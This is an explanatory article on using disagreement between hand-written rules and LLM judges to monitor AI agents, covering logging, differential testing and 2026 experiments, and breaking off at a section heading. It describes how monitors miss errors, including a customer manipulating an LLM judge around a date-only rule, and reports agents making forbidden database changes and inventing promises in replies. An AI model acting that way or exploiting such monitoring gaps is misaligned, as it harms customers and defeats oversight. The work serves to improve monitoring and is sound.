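# Disagreement between deterministic rules and model judgment as a monitoring signal

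## What it means to compare a rule with a model's judgment

Comparing a rule with a model's judgment is a way to monitor automated decisions. An organisation has a stream of items to check, such as payments, messages, or the work of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by operating software tools). It runs a short hand-written program on each item, asks a large language model (LLM) about the same item, and logs every item on which the two verdicts differ. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, because if two checks ask the same question about the same item and return opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts is wrong. It takes more work to establish which one is wrong and how many errors never reach the log.

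### The rule and the LLM judge

A case is a single item that both the rule and the model examine. Each returns a verdict of either flag, meaning something is wrong with the case, or pass, meaning nothing is. A flag on an acceptable case is a false alarm, and a pass on an unacceptable one is a miss.

A rule here is a hand-written, deterministic check, meaning that it always returns the same verdict for the same input. For example, a rule can enforce "No refunds more than 30 days after purchase" by subtracting one date from another. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that serve customers in regulated businesses, enforces 53 such rules. They check whether events happened in the required order, whether the agent had permission for the tools it used, and whether the fields it submitted match those confirmed earlier. An agent's run passes this part of the grading only if it passes every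 applicable check, and the output names any failed check and includes the recorded evidence.

A deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. If a programmer types 20 days where the refund policy has 30, the rule will give the wrong result for the same refunds every time it runs.

An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a case is acceptable. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used a typical one. It receives the transcript of a customer-service conversation, including the agent's tool calls, and returns a pass or a fail with a rationale. Language models usually generate text with some random sampling, so a judge can return different verdicts on the same transcript. This may be rare in practice, since Im's judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time across 2,160 conversations. That figure measures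 consistency, and a judge, like a rule, can be consistently wrong.

According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, checks written in code are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders are flexible and capture nuance, but they cost more, vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Comparing the two is useful because their weaknesses differ, whereas comparing two copies of the same rule would add no information because they would always agree.

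### Where the comparison takes place

In one common arrangement, the LLM judge makes the live decision while a rule runs alongside it without affecting the outcome. Engineers call this shadow mode and use it for many other pairs of decision procedures. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes an example in software that sends requests to one of several outside providers. A new decision engine logged which provider it would have chosen while the old routing continued unchanged. The two choices matched in a stable period, but during two incidents the new engine recommended provider B while live traffic kept going to provider A, whose service had degraded. Operators could review the logged choices before giving the new engine any control over routing.

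In the other arrangement, the rule and the LLM judge both grade the work of a third system, usually an AI agent. Im's paper follows one such case. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the LLM judge passes the agent's work. Im's rule ignores the conversation and compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change occurred. It flags the case. This kind of disagreement, in which the rule flags and the LLM judge passes, is a rule-only flag. The reverse is a model-only flag.

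The airline case also shows that the two sides seldom work from the same information. Im's rule works only if someone has specified, for each task, whether the database should change. The judge had no such specification and, in its basic version, no copy of the policy. A disagreement can therefore come from missing information as well as from a fault in how one side reached its verdict.

A rule and a model may be assessing different things. Anthropic's article sketches a grading scheme for an agent that handles a frustrated customer's refund. The coded checks confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than 100, and sent a confirmation. The LLM assesses, among other things, whether the agent showed empathy. An agent can be curt and still process the refund correctly, in which case a pass from the code and a flag from the LLM are both right. Before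 treating a disagreement as evidence of error, an evaluator has to make sure that both graders are assessing the same thing, which is not always possible. *trajectory-judge* (2026) had an engine of eight rules and several LLM judges grade the same agent runs. The rules cover things like the order of steps, the amounts, and whether the values an agent used had a source, but none of them checks the agent's reply to the customer. A pass from that engine means that no written check failed, which is a weaker claim than that the run was fine.

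*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a system in which the rules and the model can be compared only on texts that the rules flag. The system checks each text for five deterministic signals and sends it to an LLM judge only if at least one fires. This saves money, but the judge never receives a text that the rules passed, so the log contains no model-only flags and therefore no evidence about what the rules miss.

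### Logging a disagreement and overriding the model

A rule can run alongside a model without having any power over it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that each policy in Amazon's cloud service for AI agents is either active or log-only. The service evaluates both kinds on every request, but only active policies affect what happens. It records the results of log-only policies in traces and metrics.

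One of those metrics counts the requests on which a log-only policy fired, and another counts those on which it would have changed the decision. If an active policy already denies a request, a log-only policy that fires on it adds only to the first count, so only the second measures disagreement. AWS treats a sustained zero in the second count as a sign that activating the policy will not block current traffic. A count above zero does not show whether the changed decisions would have been better. For guardrail policies, AWS advises checking scores against labelled examples or, if there are none, against hand-classified samples.

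The main reason to log a rule's decisions before enforcing them is that rules have unforeseen side effects. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's use of several LLM vendors. Its operators run new controls in shadow mode on real traffic, without blocking anything, until they understand the effect. They do this because a rule that goes live directly applies to usage already counted and can start blocking requests at once.

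Other designers give the rule priority over the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends making deterministic checks the "controlling authority" and the LLM a bounded adviser that cannot approve anything the checks have rejected. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) ranks legal constraints above internal policies and internal policies above the model's score, and a match on a hard regulatory rule overrides the model's decision. Giving the rule priority makes sense where it restates a law and a violation is intolerable, but less sense where it is a rough proxy for what the organisation cares about, as many useful rules are.

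Letting the rule override the model also makes the comparison less useful as evidence. When the override is automatic, nobody has a pressing reason to check whether the rule was right. Nobody sees the consequences of the model's decision either, so if the rule blocks a payment the model would have approved, no one finds out whether the payment would have caused trouble. An organisation can still record what the model would have decided, and probably should. The following example assumes there is no override, so the LLM judge decides and the rule's result is only logged.

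### A worked example: 10,000 refunds a day

In this invented example, a company reviews 10,000 refunds a day for violations of its refund policy. An LLM judge reads each refund and the customer's messages, then passes or flags the refund. A rule silently checks the same refund. On an ordinary day, the results look like this.

| Verdicts | Refunds | True violations among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 100 | 90 |
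| Rule-only flag | 250 | 50 |
| Model-only flag | 150 | 45 |
| Both pass | 9,500 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 245 |

A real operator sees only the first column of numbers and can work out from it that the rule flagged 350 refunds and the LLM judge 250. The disagreement rate is the share of cases judged by both sides on which their verdicts differ. Here it is (250 + 150) / 10,000, or 4%.

The second column divides the 400 disagreements into four groups. Of the 250 rule-only flags, 50 are violations that the LLM judge missed and 200 are false alarms by the rule. Of the 150 model-only flags, 45 are violations that the rule missed and 105 are false alarms by the LLM judge. If the company had let the rule override the model, it would have stopped 50 more bad refunds a day but refused 200 good ones. The operator needs the second column to judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, which also depends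 on how much a bad refund costs and how angry a refused customer gets.

The company can fill in part of the column by having people review the evidence in some or all of the 400 disagreements and decide which side was right, a step called adjudication. This doesn't cover the rows where the verdicts match. In those rows, both sides flagged the same 10 acceptable refunds and passed the same 60 violations. These 70 cases are shared errors, in which both sides give the same wrong verdict, so the log shows no disagreement for them. The 60 missed violations are about a quarter of all the violations that day.

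### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers have long faced the operator's problem. To test a program, an engineer needs a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect, which the field has called a test oracle since 1978. Many programs have no such oracle. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that no one can know it in all but the most trivial cases. The last column of the refund table is ground truth in this sense. Im applies the same vocabulary to AI agents, noting that a benchmark comes with an answer key but a deployed service usually has none, so companies use an LLM judge instead.

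The survey also defines two standards for an imperfect oracle. An oracle is sound if every behaviour it accepts is truly correct, which means it has no misses. It is complete if it accepts every truly correct behaviour, which means it has no false alarms. The rule and the LLM judge in the refund example are neither sound nor complete, but comparing two such checks may expose some of the faults in each.

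In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and a vote settles any difference. They conjectured that independent work would make identical faults much rarer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the stronger assumption that the versions' failures are statistically independent, and it did not hold. Voting would not work at the refund desk in any case, because one rule and one LLM judge that disagree cannot form a majority.

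In 1981 Davis and Weyuker described a test that is closer to comparing a rule with a model's judgment. They were concerned with programs written, in a phrase Barr and colleagues quote, "in order to determine the answer in the first place", so nobody can look up the correct output. They proposed a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another programming language. If the two versions are *f*₁ and *f*₂, the test accepts an input *x* when *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*). The test checks only for agreement, so two versions with the same fault pass.

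Differential testing made the idea routine in industry. William McKeeman, who worked at the computer maker DIGITAL on compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run, described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998). Testers feed the same automatically generated program to several compilers and compare the results. Each difference is a possible bug. The method uses cheap computer time instead of human effort to work out what every test should produce. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google later adopted the approach, running two versions of a program on the same input.

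Several of McKeeman's observations apply almost unchanged to rules and LLM judges. Two compilers can differ and both be correct because the C standard leaves some choices open, and a refund policy that allows staff discretion will have the same effect. Most of the bugs the method exposed were in the comparison compilers rather than DIGITAL's own, which is a reason not to assume that the newer or less familiar system is the one that is wrong. A single bug also keeps producing differences until someone fixes it, so 250 rule-only flags may have far fewer than 250 causes. McKeeman thought the method easiest to apply to software with few known errors, where differences are rare enough for people to examine each one, and that may not be the case for the refund company, which has 400 disagreements a day.

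### What the log is for

A compiler tester and the operator of a disagreement log both want to find bugs. The operator also has two other aims, because the log covers live cases over a long period.

The operator wants to know whether the rule or the model was wrong on a given refund, and how often each is wrong overall. The 4% disagreement rate is relevant, but it is not an error rate for either one.

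The disagreement rate can also change because of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the model's behaviour or what counts as correct. If the rate climbs from 4% to 7% in a month, the supplier may have updated the model, customers may have started returning a different kind of product, or the company may have changed its policy without anyone editing the rule. An unedited rule produces the same result for the same refund as it did last month, so it is a fixed point of comparison, though it can go out of date.

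The last concern is that a customer might write a message designed to persuade the LLM judge that an invalid refund is valid. A rule that only subtracts two dates doesn't use the message, so successful manipulation of the judge could show up as a rule-only flag, but only if the refund breaks something the rule checks. A customer who knows that the rule checks only dates can submit a false claim of damage on day 29, and if the message convinces the judge, both the rule and the judge pass the refund.

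## Writing the rules and logging the comparison

A rule can only catch errors that leave a trace in the data it reads. Setting up a comparison therefore starts with choosing that data, and the choice limits what the disagreements can reveal.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule puts a limit on a value. At the simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge*, one rule flags any refund that differs from the authorised amount by a cent or more. That limit comes from the policy, but many other limits are tuned. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for data-processing code written by language models. It warns when a step drops 30% of the rows in a table and treats a 90% drop as critical, and its designers tuned both thresholds on 30 development tasks. A rule based only on row counts cannot distinguish a faulty filter that discards good data from a legitimate step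 that adds up daily sales into monthly totals, because both can trigger the 30% warning.

Other rules check recorded state, such as a database entry or the log of an agent's tool calls. The checker in *trajectory-judge* flags a refund on an order that belongs to someone other than the verified customer. It also keeps a set of values the agent could have obtained legitimately. The set starts with the email address and order number in the request and grows with each successful lookup. If the agent passes a tool a product code outside the set, the checker flags the code as invented.

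Reading an application's state directly removes some guesswork. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, had people grade 120 completed tasks. A hard-coded verifier that inspected the application's state afterwards matched the human verdict on 113 of them, while an LLM judge that worked from the agent's recorded actions and screenshots matched it on 95. But somebody has to know where each application stores its results and write the check.

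A rule can also require steps to happen in a certain order, but it is easy to make such a rule too strict. The eight original rules in *trajectory-judge* missed agents that looked up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy. Its author, Hadi Mohammadi, then wrote a ninth rule that required the full sequence of steps. It caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. The lack of false alarms was expected, because the script that produced the clean runs followed exactly that sequence. When a real model drove the agent, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed. In 25 of the 27, the agent had escalated the case to a human more than once. A looser version that allowed extra steps still flagged 17 runs, in which the agent had escalated without checking eligibility. It is debatable whether those 17 runs were faulty, because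 the written procedure requires that check before any money moves, and escalating a case does not move money.

Consistency rules compare two outputs that ought to match, such as the amount in the agent's reply and the amount in the refund record. They work only where there is something to compare, and a promise in the reply that a courier will call tomorrow may have no counterpart in any record.

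Text-pattern rules search for particular words or strings. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. One of its rules rejects answers that refer to another computing facility, but a word list cannot distinguish an answer that recommends the wrong machine from one that warns against it. Another rule finds the file paths, software modules and web addresses in an answer and looks up whether they exist. This gives better evidence, because the pattern only has to find the references and the lookup tests them.

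Even a well-made rule may apply a different standard from the judge's. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule that tests whether the record of an agent's tool calls supports its answer with an LLM judge asked whether the record supports every factual claim in the answer. Over 1,917 runs, the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but they would have agreed on 85.5% if the rule had accepted every answer that the judge accepted. The rule therefore rejected roughly six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted, so the judge was not just applying a stricter version of the same test. This does not fit *AgentLTL*'s conclusion that the judge treats satisfying the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

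### The 1990 experiment on self-checks

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, a 1990 paper by Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall, reports an experiment that suggests rules of this length are harder to get right than they look. The researchers hired 24 computer science graduate students to write self-checks, which are pieces of code that a program runs to detect errors in its own work. They assigned three students to each of eight programs from Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of N-version programming, all of which implemented the same specification for a missile-defence system.

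Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then read the assigned program and added more checks to it. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting among several versions.

Few of the checks detected anything. Some reported errors that did not exist, and some of the added code introduced new faults into the programs. The students differed greatly in their ability to write useful checks. Checks based on the specification alone did worse than a combination of those and checks written while looking at the code. Someone writing a refund rule often has only the equivalent of the specification, which is the policy document, and knows little about how the payment system stores a purchase date.

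Some checks that could have worked failed because the student had put them in the wrong place. A correct test misses the error if it sits on a branch that the failing run never takes, or before the line that causes the error. Refund rules can fail in the same way. A rule that runs when the agent proposes a refund checks only the proposed amount, so it won't catch a later step that pays out a different amount.

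The checks' one clear advantage was access to the program's internal state. They found faults that had escaped an earlier vote among 28 versions on a million random inputs. Voting compares only final answers, so it misses a fault that spoils an intermediate value but leaves the final answer right. A check inside the program can test that value. Comparing intermediate values across versions would not have helped, because separately written programs can compute the same answer in different ways.

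The experiment covered 24 students and one application, so it gives no estimate of how many errors a rule would catch at a refund desk. But the advantage of reading internal state should carry over. If an agent skips the eligibility check and still sends a normal reply, a rule can catch the error only by reading the tool calls.

### Model assertions

Nobody can read a neural network the way the students could read the programs they were checking. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes checks on a model's inputs and outputs instead. A model assertion is a function that takes recent inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score. Any score above 0 means that an error is likely. One assertion compares two object detectors in a self-driving car, one that uses camera images and one that uses LIDAR, which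 measures distance with laser pulses. It counts the objects that only the LIDAR detector found. Another looks for cars that vanish from a video and reappear moments later. A software library runs the assertions after each call to the model and records any errors.

For common cases, the library can generate the assertion itself. The developer specifies which outputs belong to the same object, which attributes should stay constant, and the minimum time a state should last. For heart recordings, that minimum is 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. If a classifier switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds, the assertion fires.

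Kang and colleagues tried six assertions, each at most 60 lines of code, on television news, street video, driving data and heart recordings. For each assertion, they inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged examples by hand and found that between 88% and 100% contained a real model error. This is better than the 1990 students' results, but the test was also easier. The researchers wrote assertions for errors that they or their contacts had already noticed, and the television segments came from a lab that knew they were problematic. They also inspected only flagged examples, so the results don't show how many errors the assertions missed.

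Their most useful finding for monitoring is that assertions can catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Detectors attach a confidence score to each output, and reviewers often look for errors among the low scores. In the street video, the assertions caught errors with scores as high as the 94th percentile of all detections. A reviewer starting from the lowest scores would have reached the highest-scoring of these errors near the end, if at all. An LLM judge's stated confidence has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues found that it was often highest where their judge already agreed with the rules.

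Since 2020, researchers have put much of their effort into choosing good assertions. *SPADE* (2024) chooses them for software built on LLMs. An output passes only if it satisfies every assertion in the set, so each new assertion can add correct flags and false alarms but never removes any. *SPADE* looks for a small set that catches a large share of real failures and wrongly fails few good outputs. By those measures, the rule in the refund example catches 140 of the 245 violations, or 57%, and wrongly flags 210 of the 9,755 acceptable refunds, or 2.2%. Developers can't know these figures for every future output, so *SPADE* estimates them from examples.

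*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to select rules for checking the equations that an LLM writes to solve word problems. An expert drafts candidate rules, such as one that flags a solution with too many equations. An algorithm then keeps adding the rule that catches the most further errors, within a limit on false positives. The algorithm needs only about 100 labelled examples, but someone still has to think of the candidates. Even when the developers interviewed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) knew what they wanted to check, they struggled to find the right code for it. According to the paper, their criteria are also likely to change as new outputs come in.

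### When a rule does not apply

In Kang and colleagues' scheme, a score of 0 counts as an abstention, whether the output passed the assertion's check or there was nothing to check. This is harmless for collecting errors. But a comparison with an LLM judge also involves counting agreements, so a rule needs a third verdict, "does not apply", for cases where its data are missing or its requirement is irrelevant.

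Suppose the refund company takes on another 5,000 refunds a day, all for gifts with no recorded purchase date. The 30-day rule can't be applied without that date. If the programmer lets the rule return a pass anyway and the LLM judge flags 100 of the gifts, the log gains 100 model-only flags and 4,900 agreements, none of which is a real comparison because the rule had no date to check. The disagreement rate falls from 4% to 500 / 15,000, or 3.3%, although the results for the original 10,000 refunds are unchanged. An operator might also conclude from the extra model-only flags that the rule has started to miss refunds it should flag.

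The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let *c* be the rule's coverage, meaning the share of cases on which it returns a flag or a pass. Let *d* be the disagreement rate on those cases, and *m* the share of the remaining cases that the judge flags. Counting "does not apply" as a pass gives a logged rate of

*c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *m*.

Here *c* is two thirds, *d* is 4% and *m* is 2%, which gives 3.3%. If the judge had flagged 500 of the gifts instead of 100, *m* would be 10% and the logged rate would have risen to 6%. The distortion can therefore go in either direction, and it changes whenever the mix of cases does. Calculating the disagreement rate only on the cases the rule covers fixes this, and coverage should be reported next to it. A sudden drop in coverage is also worth investigating, because it may mean that a data field has stopped arriving.

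Jiang and colleagues use 28 rules to diagnose why the supercomputer assistant's answers fail. The rules run in a fixed order, and the first match determines the diagnosis. A condition whose data are missing counts as false, so missing data cannot trigger a diagnosis. An answer that cites no paths, modules or web addresses gets "n/a" on the citation check instead of a zero. The verdict "no failure" requires positive evidence that the answer was good, and cases the rules cannot settle go into a separate "unknown" category.

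The "unknown" category at first held 900 of 2,174 answers (41.4%). In 684 of them, a test of the retrieved documents had returned no verdict. After the researchers revised the test, the category shrank to 309 answers (14.2%). Of the 684, the system now classed 198 as having no failure and traced at least 372 to a specific cause. If it had treated a missing verdict as a pass from the beginning, it would have recorded all of those failures as good answers. The new diagnoses come from the system itself, and experts have checked only a small sample, but a few misclassified answers can't explain a difference this large.

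The LLM judge also needs a third verdict, for replies that the software cannot interpret. Without one, the log records a formatting error as a judgment. Im counted such a reply as a fail, while the code in *trajectory-judge* would have counted it as a pass, though no such reply occurred there.

Some judges can also refer a case to a person. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a rule set and four LLM judges that could allow an agent's action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review. On 560 actions for which blocking was the correct response, one judge asked for review 47 times. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Yang reports both sets of results because the right count depends on whether a person is available to review the referred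 actions.

### Keeping the two verdicts apart

If the judge's prompt includes the rule's verdict, the judge's agreement is weak evidence that the rule was right. A programmer can include the verdict by accident, for instance by pasting in a whole case record that contains it.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how an earlier verdict affects a model's judgment. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with an acceptance threshold of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. In a separate test on company data with human labels, wrong labels in the prompt blocked 48% of error corrections and flipped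 10% of correct judgments. A warning to disregard the extra information did not reduce the shift in scores, but it helped somewhat on the company data.

These models are all fairly old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But giving the judge tools does not seem to be enough to prevent this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from an earlier "expert" screening, and it still marked the run as a failure.

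In the refund example, suppose the judge sees the rule's verdict and adopts it in half of the 400 disagreements, spread evenly over the four groups. The disagreement rate drops from 4% to 2%. But the rule was wrong in 245 of the 400, so about 122 of its mistakes become shared errors, which rise from 70 a day to about 192. The judge also corrects about 78 of its own mistakes. That is fewer than the 122 it adds, so the company makes more wrong decisions even though the disagreement rate is lower.

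The judge's output cannot affect a rule that only subtracts dates, but it can influence the person who maintains the rule. A programmer who adjusts a rule while looking at the judge's verdicts will tend to make the two agree, so it is safer to settle the rule's details on cases that people have labelled. Some rules, including several of Jiang and colleagues', also take a model's output as an input, so the rule and the judge are not fully separate to begin with.

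*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) used rules to sort the plans that LLM agents wrote before bidding into ten types. An LLM judge then sorted 2,573 of the plans. It saw the text and the general kind of bidding mechanism, but not the bid, the agent's model or the rule's label. The judge chose the same type as the rules for 43% of the plans, and 64% when the researchers merged the types into broader groups. It almost never recognised one type, plans that aim to avoid overpaying, so the researchers reported that type only in combination with a similar one. They might have missed this problem if the judge had seen the labels.

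Information can leak in less obvious ways. In Yang's data, each action came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of actions to block contained a word that revealed the answer. On one group of cases, a judge missed five dangerous actions without the descriptions and none with them. Yang removed the descriptions, then searched the prompts for 17 forbidden terms and found none. The software running the judges was later found to have been adding the titles of nine project notes to their context. A second collection without the notes changed only a few verdicts, but an operator cannot count on that and should inspect everything the model receives.

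Jiang and colleagues use their judge as an auditor, so they show it the rule's decision. The judge searches the documentation itself and, if it disagrees, names the evidence it disputes, which gives a human reviewer something specific to check. But its agreement is weaker evidence because it has already seen the rule's decision. An operator who wants both benefits can first log the judge's verdict without showing it that decision, then ask for the audit in a separate call.

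### The log record

The log needs an entry for every case, including those where the rule and the judge agree, since the disagreement rate depends on them too. The entry for one refund might look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Refund 48213 |
| Data the rule read | Purchase on 3 March, request on 8 April |
| Text the judge received | Exact copy of the full input |
| Rule and version | Refund window, version 4 |
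| Model and prompt | Model requested, model that answered, prompt version 12, sampling settings |
| Rule's verdict and reason | Flag: 36 days, limit 30 |
| Judge's verdict and reason | Pass: the customer says the parcel came late |
| Time | Rule at 14:02:07, judge at 14:02:09 |

The logged copy of the judge's input has to be exact because software often shortens the input before the judge receives it. Im's judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the software cut the middle out of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. When the missing part contains the decisive fact, the fault lies with the software, and a reviewer can discover this only by reading the text the judge received.

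The log should identify the individual rule because some rules deserve more trust than others. Jiang and colleagues let their judge overturn a diagnosis only if it came from one of seven kinds of rule, whose evidence the judge can check independently. For all other rules, the system records the disagreement and keeps the diagnosis. They also tried letting the judge overturn a diagnosis whenever its stated confidence was high, but the resulting diagnoses matched the experts' less often.

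Logging the model name from the request is not enough, because a different model may answer. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had served each call. The older version handled 79% of the actions that should be blocked in one collection of cases and 32% in another, so a researcher who missed the switch could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between collections.

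Even an unchanged model can behave differently on new software. Mohammadi reran a judge from *trajectory-judge* two months later with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the program that runs the model. The judge, which read only the customer's request and the agent's reply, repeated its earlier decision on 289 of 400 runs, while a judge that read every step repeated its decision on 392. A requested setting can also fail to take effect. Jiang and colleagues requested a temperature of 0, which should remove most random variation, but the gateway to the model did not apply it, and differences between two otherwise identical runs changed 16% of the diagnoses. They now store the model's intermediate output and reuse it when they repeat an analysis.

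The rule's reason should include the values it compared, so that a reviewer can repeat the comparison. The judge's reason can direct a reviewer to the relevant passage, but it is less dependable because, as *trajectory-judge* points out, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The times matter because the records can change between the two checks. Suppose a rule flags any refund on an order that has already had one. If the rule runs a minute after a valid first refund is paid, it will find that same refund in the database and flag it. The judge, which read the case before the refund was paid, will pass it. The timestamps will show the cause, but it is better to avoid the problem by having the rule and the judge work from the same saved copy of the case.

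## What rules and LLM judges each catch on the same agent runs

When the log shows that a rule and an LLM judge disagreed on a case, the operator wants to know what kind of error usually causes such a disagreement. Several experiments from 2026 help answer this by testing rules and LLM judges on the same agent runs and comparing both with a separate answer key.

Averages over many runs can't replace comparing a rule and a judge on each run. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models with coded checks and with criteria that an LLM assessed. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But the checks and the criteria covered different requirements, and each ranking averages over 600 tasks, so a rule and a judge could still disagree about many individual runs.

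### Forbidden changes to a database

Im had two agent models repeatedly attempt 90 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, 50 for an airline and 40 for a retailer, producing 2,160 conversations. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the outcome, mainly the final state of the database, with a reference answer. Im also tested an LLM judge that read the transcript, both with and without the company's policy in its prompt. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The last method was the rule from the earlier airline example, which checks only whether a database change was expected and whether one occurred.

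The judge almost always repeated its own verdict, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed 17 that the benchmark passed. The judge and the rule disagreed on 21.8% of the conversations, and in at least nine in ten of those disagreements, only the rule flagged the conversation.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change it should have refused. The rule flagged all 11. The judge, given shortened transcripts, passed all 11 with or without the policy. Given full transcripts, it passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it.

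The rule's perfect score follows from how Im defined this group. It contained the conversations in which the labellers found the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the benchmark's annotation did not call for. The rule flags every such change, so it could not have missed any of these conversations. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which the labellers found something wrong with the agent's decision about whether to change the database. The rule flagged 24 of these, and GPT-4.1 mini flagged between 6 and 9, depending on its input. In 25 of the rule's 29 misses, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

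The broader question is whether the agent handled the request correctly. Based on the labels, it failed to in about 43% of all conversations. The rule wrongly passed an estimated 21.6% of all conversations, which is half of the faulty ones, and the judge wrongly passed 39.9%, which is more than nine in ten of the faulty ones. Each wrongly flagged just under 2% of conversations.

Im also gave the 120 labelled conversations, without any shortening, to two stronger judges.

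| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations flagged (of 55) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |

Even without the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, caught more of the wrong decisions than the rule did. It also flagged more correct conversations, and its overall agreement with the human labels was statistically indistinguishable from the rule's. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but flagged 40 of the 55 conversations that the labellers had found entirely correct. The rule flagged two of those 55, so at least 38 of the judge's false alarms would appear in a log as model-only flags. If an operator replaced GPT-4.1 mini with this judge,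 the log would change from mostly rule-only flags to mostly model-only flags, even though the agent had not changed.

Most companies could not easily run this rule, because it needs the expected answer for each task, which the benchmark supplied here. Im suggests that a company could specify the answer for each type of request. That would work for requests that should never lead to a change, but an airline allows some cancellations and refuses others, so the type of request does not determine the answer. The airline would have to write out the conditions on fares and timing, and the result would no longer be a one-bit rule.

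The number of errors to catch also varied. Without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. The airline's policy contains many more reasons to refuse a request. A retailer running the same rule would have seen very few rule-only flags of this kind, however weak its judge.

### Planting faults in correct runs

Human labels are expensive, and people often disagree about what a policy requires. Fault injection avoids both problems. A researcher takes a correct run, changes one thing in it, and checks whether an evaluator flags the altered copy. Because the researcher made the change, they already know the right verdict, the type of fault and the step that contains it. Software engineers have checked their test suites this way for about half a century.

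The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is a poor measure by itself. At the refund desk in *trajectory-judge*, an 8-billion-parameter model flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones, so its verdicts didn't help tell the two apart.

Paired discrimination exposes this by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Suppose there are *n* such pairs. Let *b*₁₀ be the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct one. Then

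Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*.

A judge's score is its flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their correct originals. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0. The 8-billion-parameter model scored −0.01.

A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, did far better when it read every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged 257 of the 300 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct runs. The eight original rules flagged 200 faulty runs, catching every fault of four of the six types and none of the other two. The model missed only 2 of those 200 and flagged 59 faulty runs that the rules missed. Fifty of those 59 had the repeated order lookups that led Mohammadi to write the ninth rule.

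The rules and the judge both missed the remaining 41 faults. In each, the agent's reply contained an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. Unlike the rules, the judge reads the reply, but in 11 of its misses it mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

This is nearly the reverse of Im's result, where rule-only flags dominated. The refund-desk judge was given the written procedure and told to compare each step with it, whereas GPT-4.1 mini was asked only for an overall verdict, usually on a polite conversation. The rules also differed, since Im's rule targeted an error that the judges tended to pass.

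### Clinical faults, type by type

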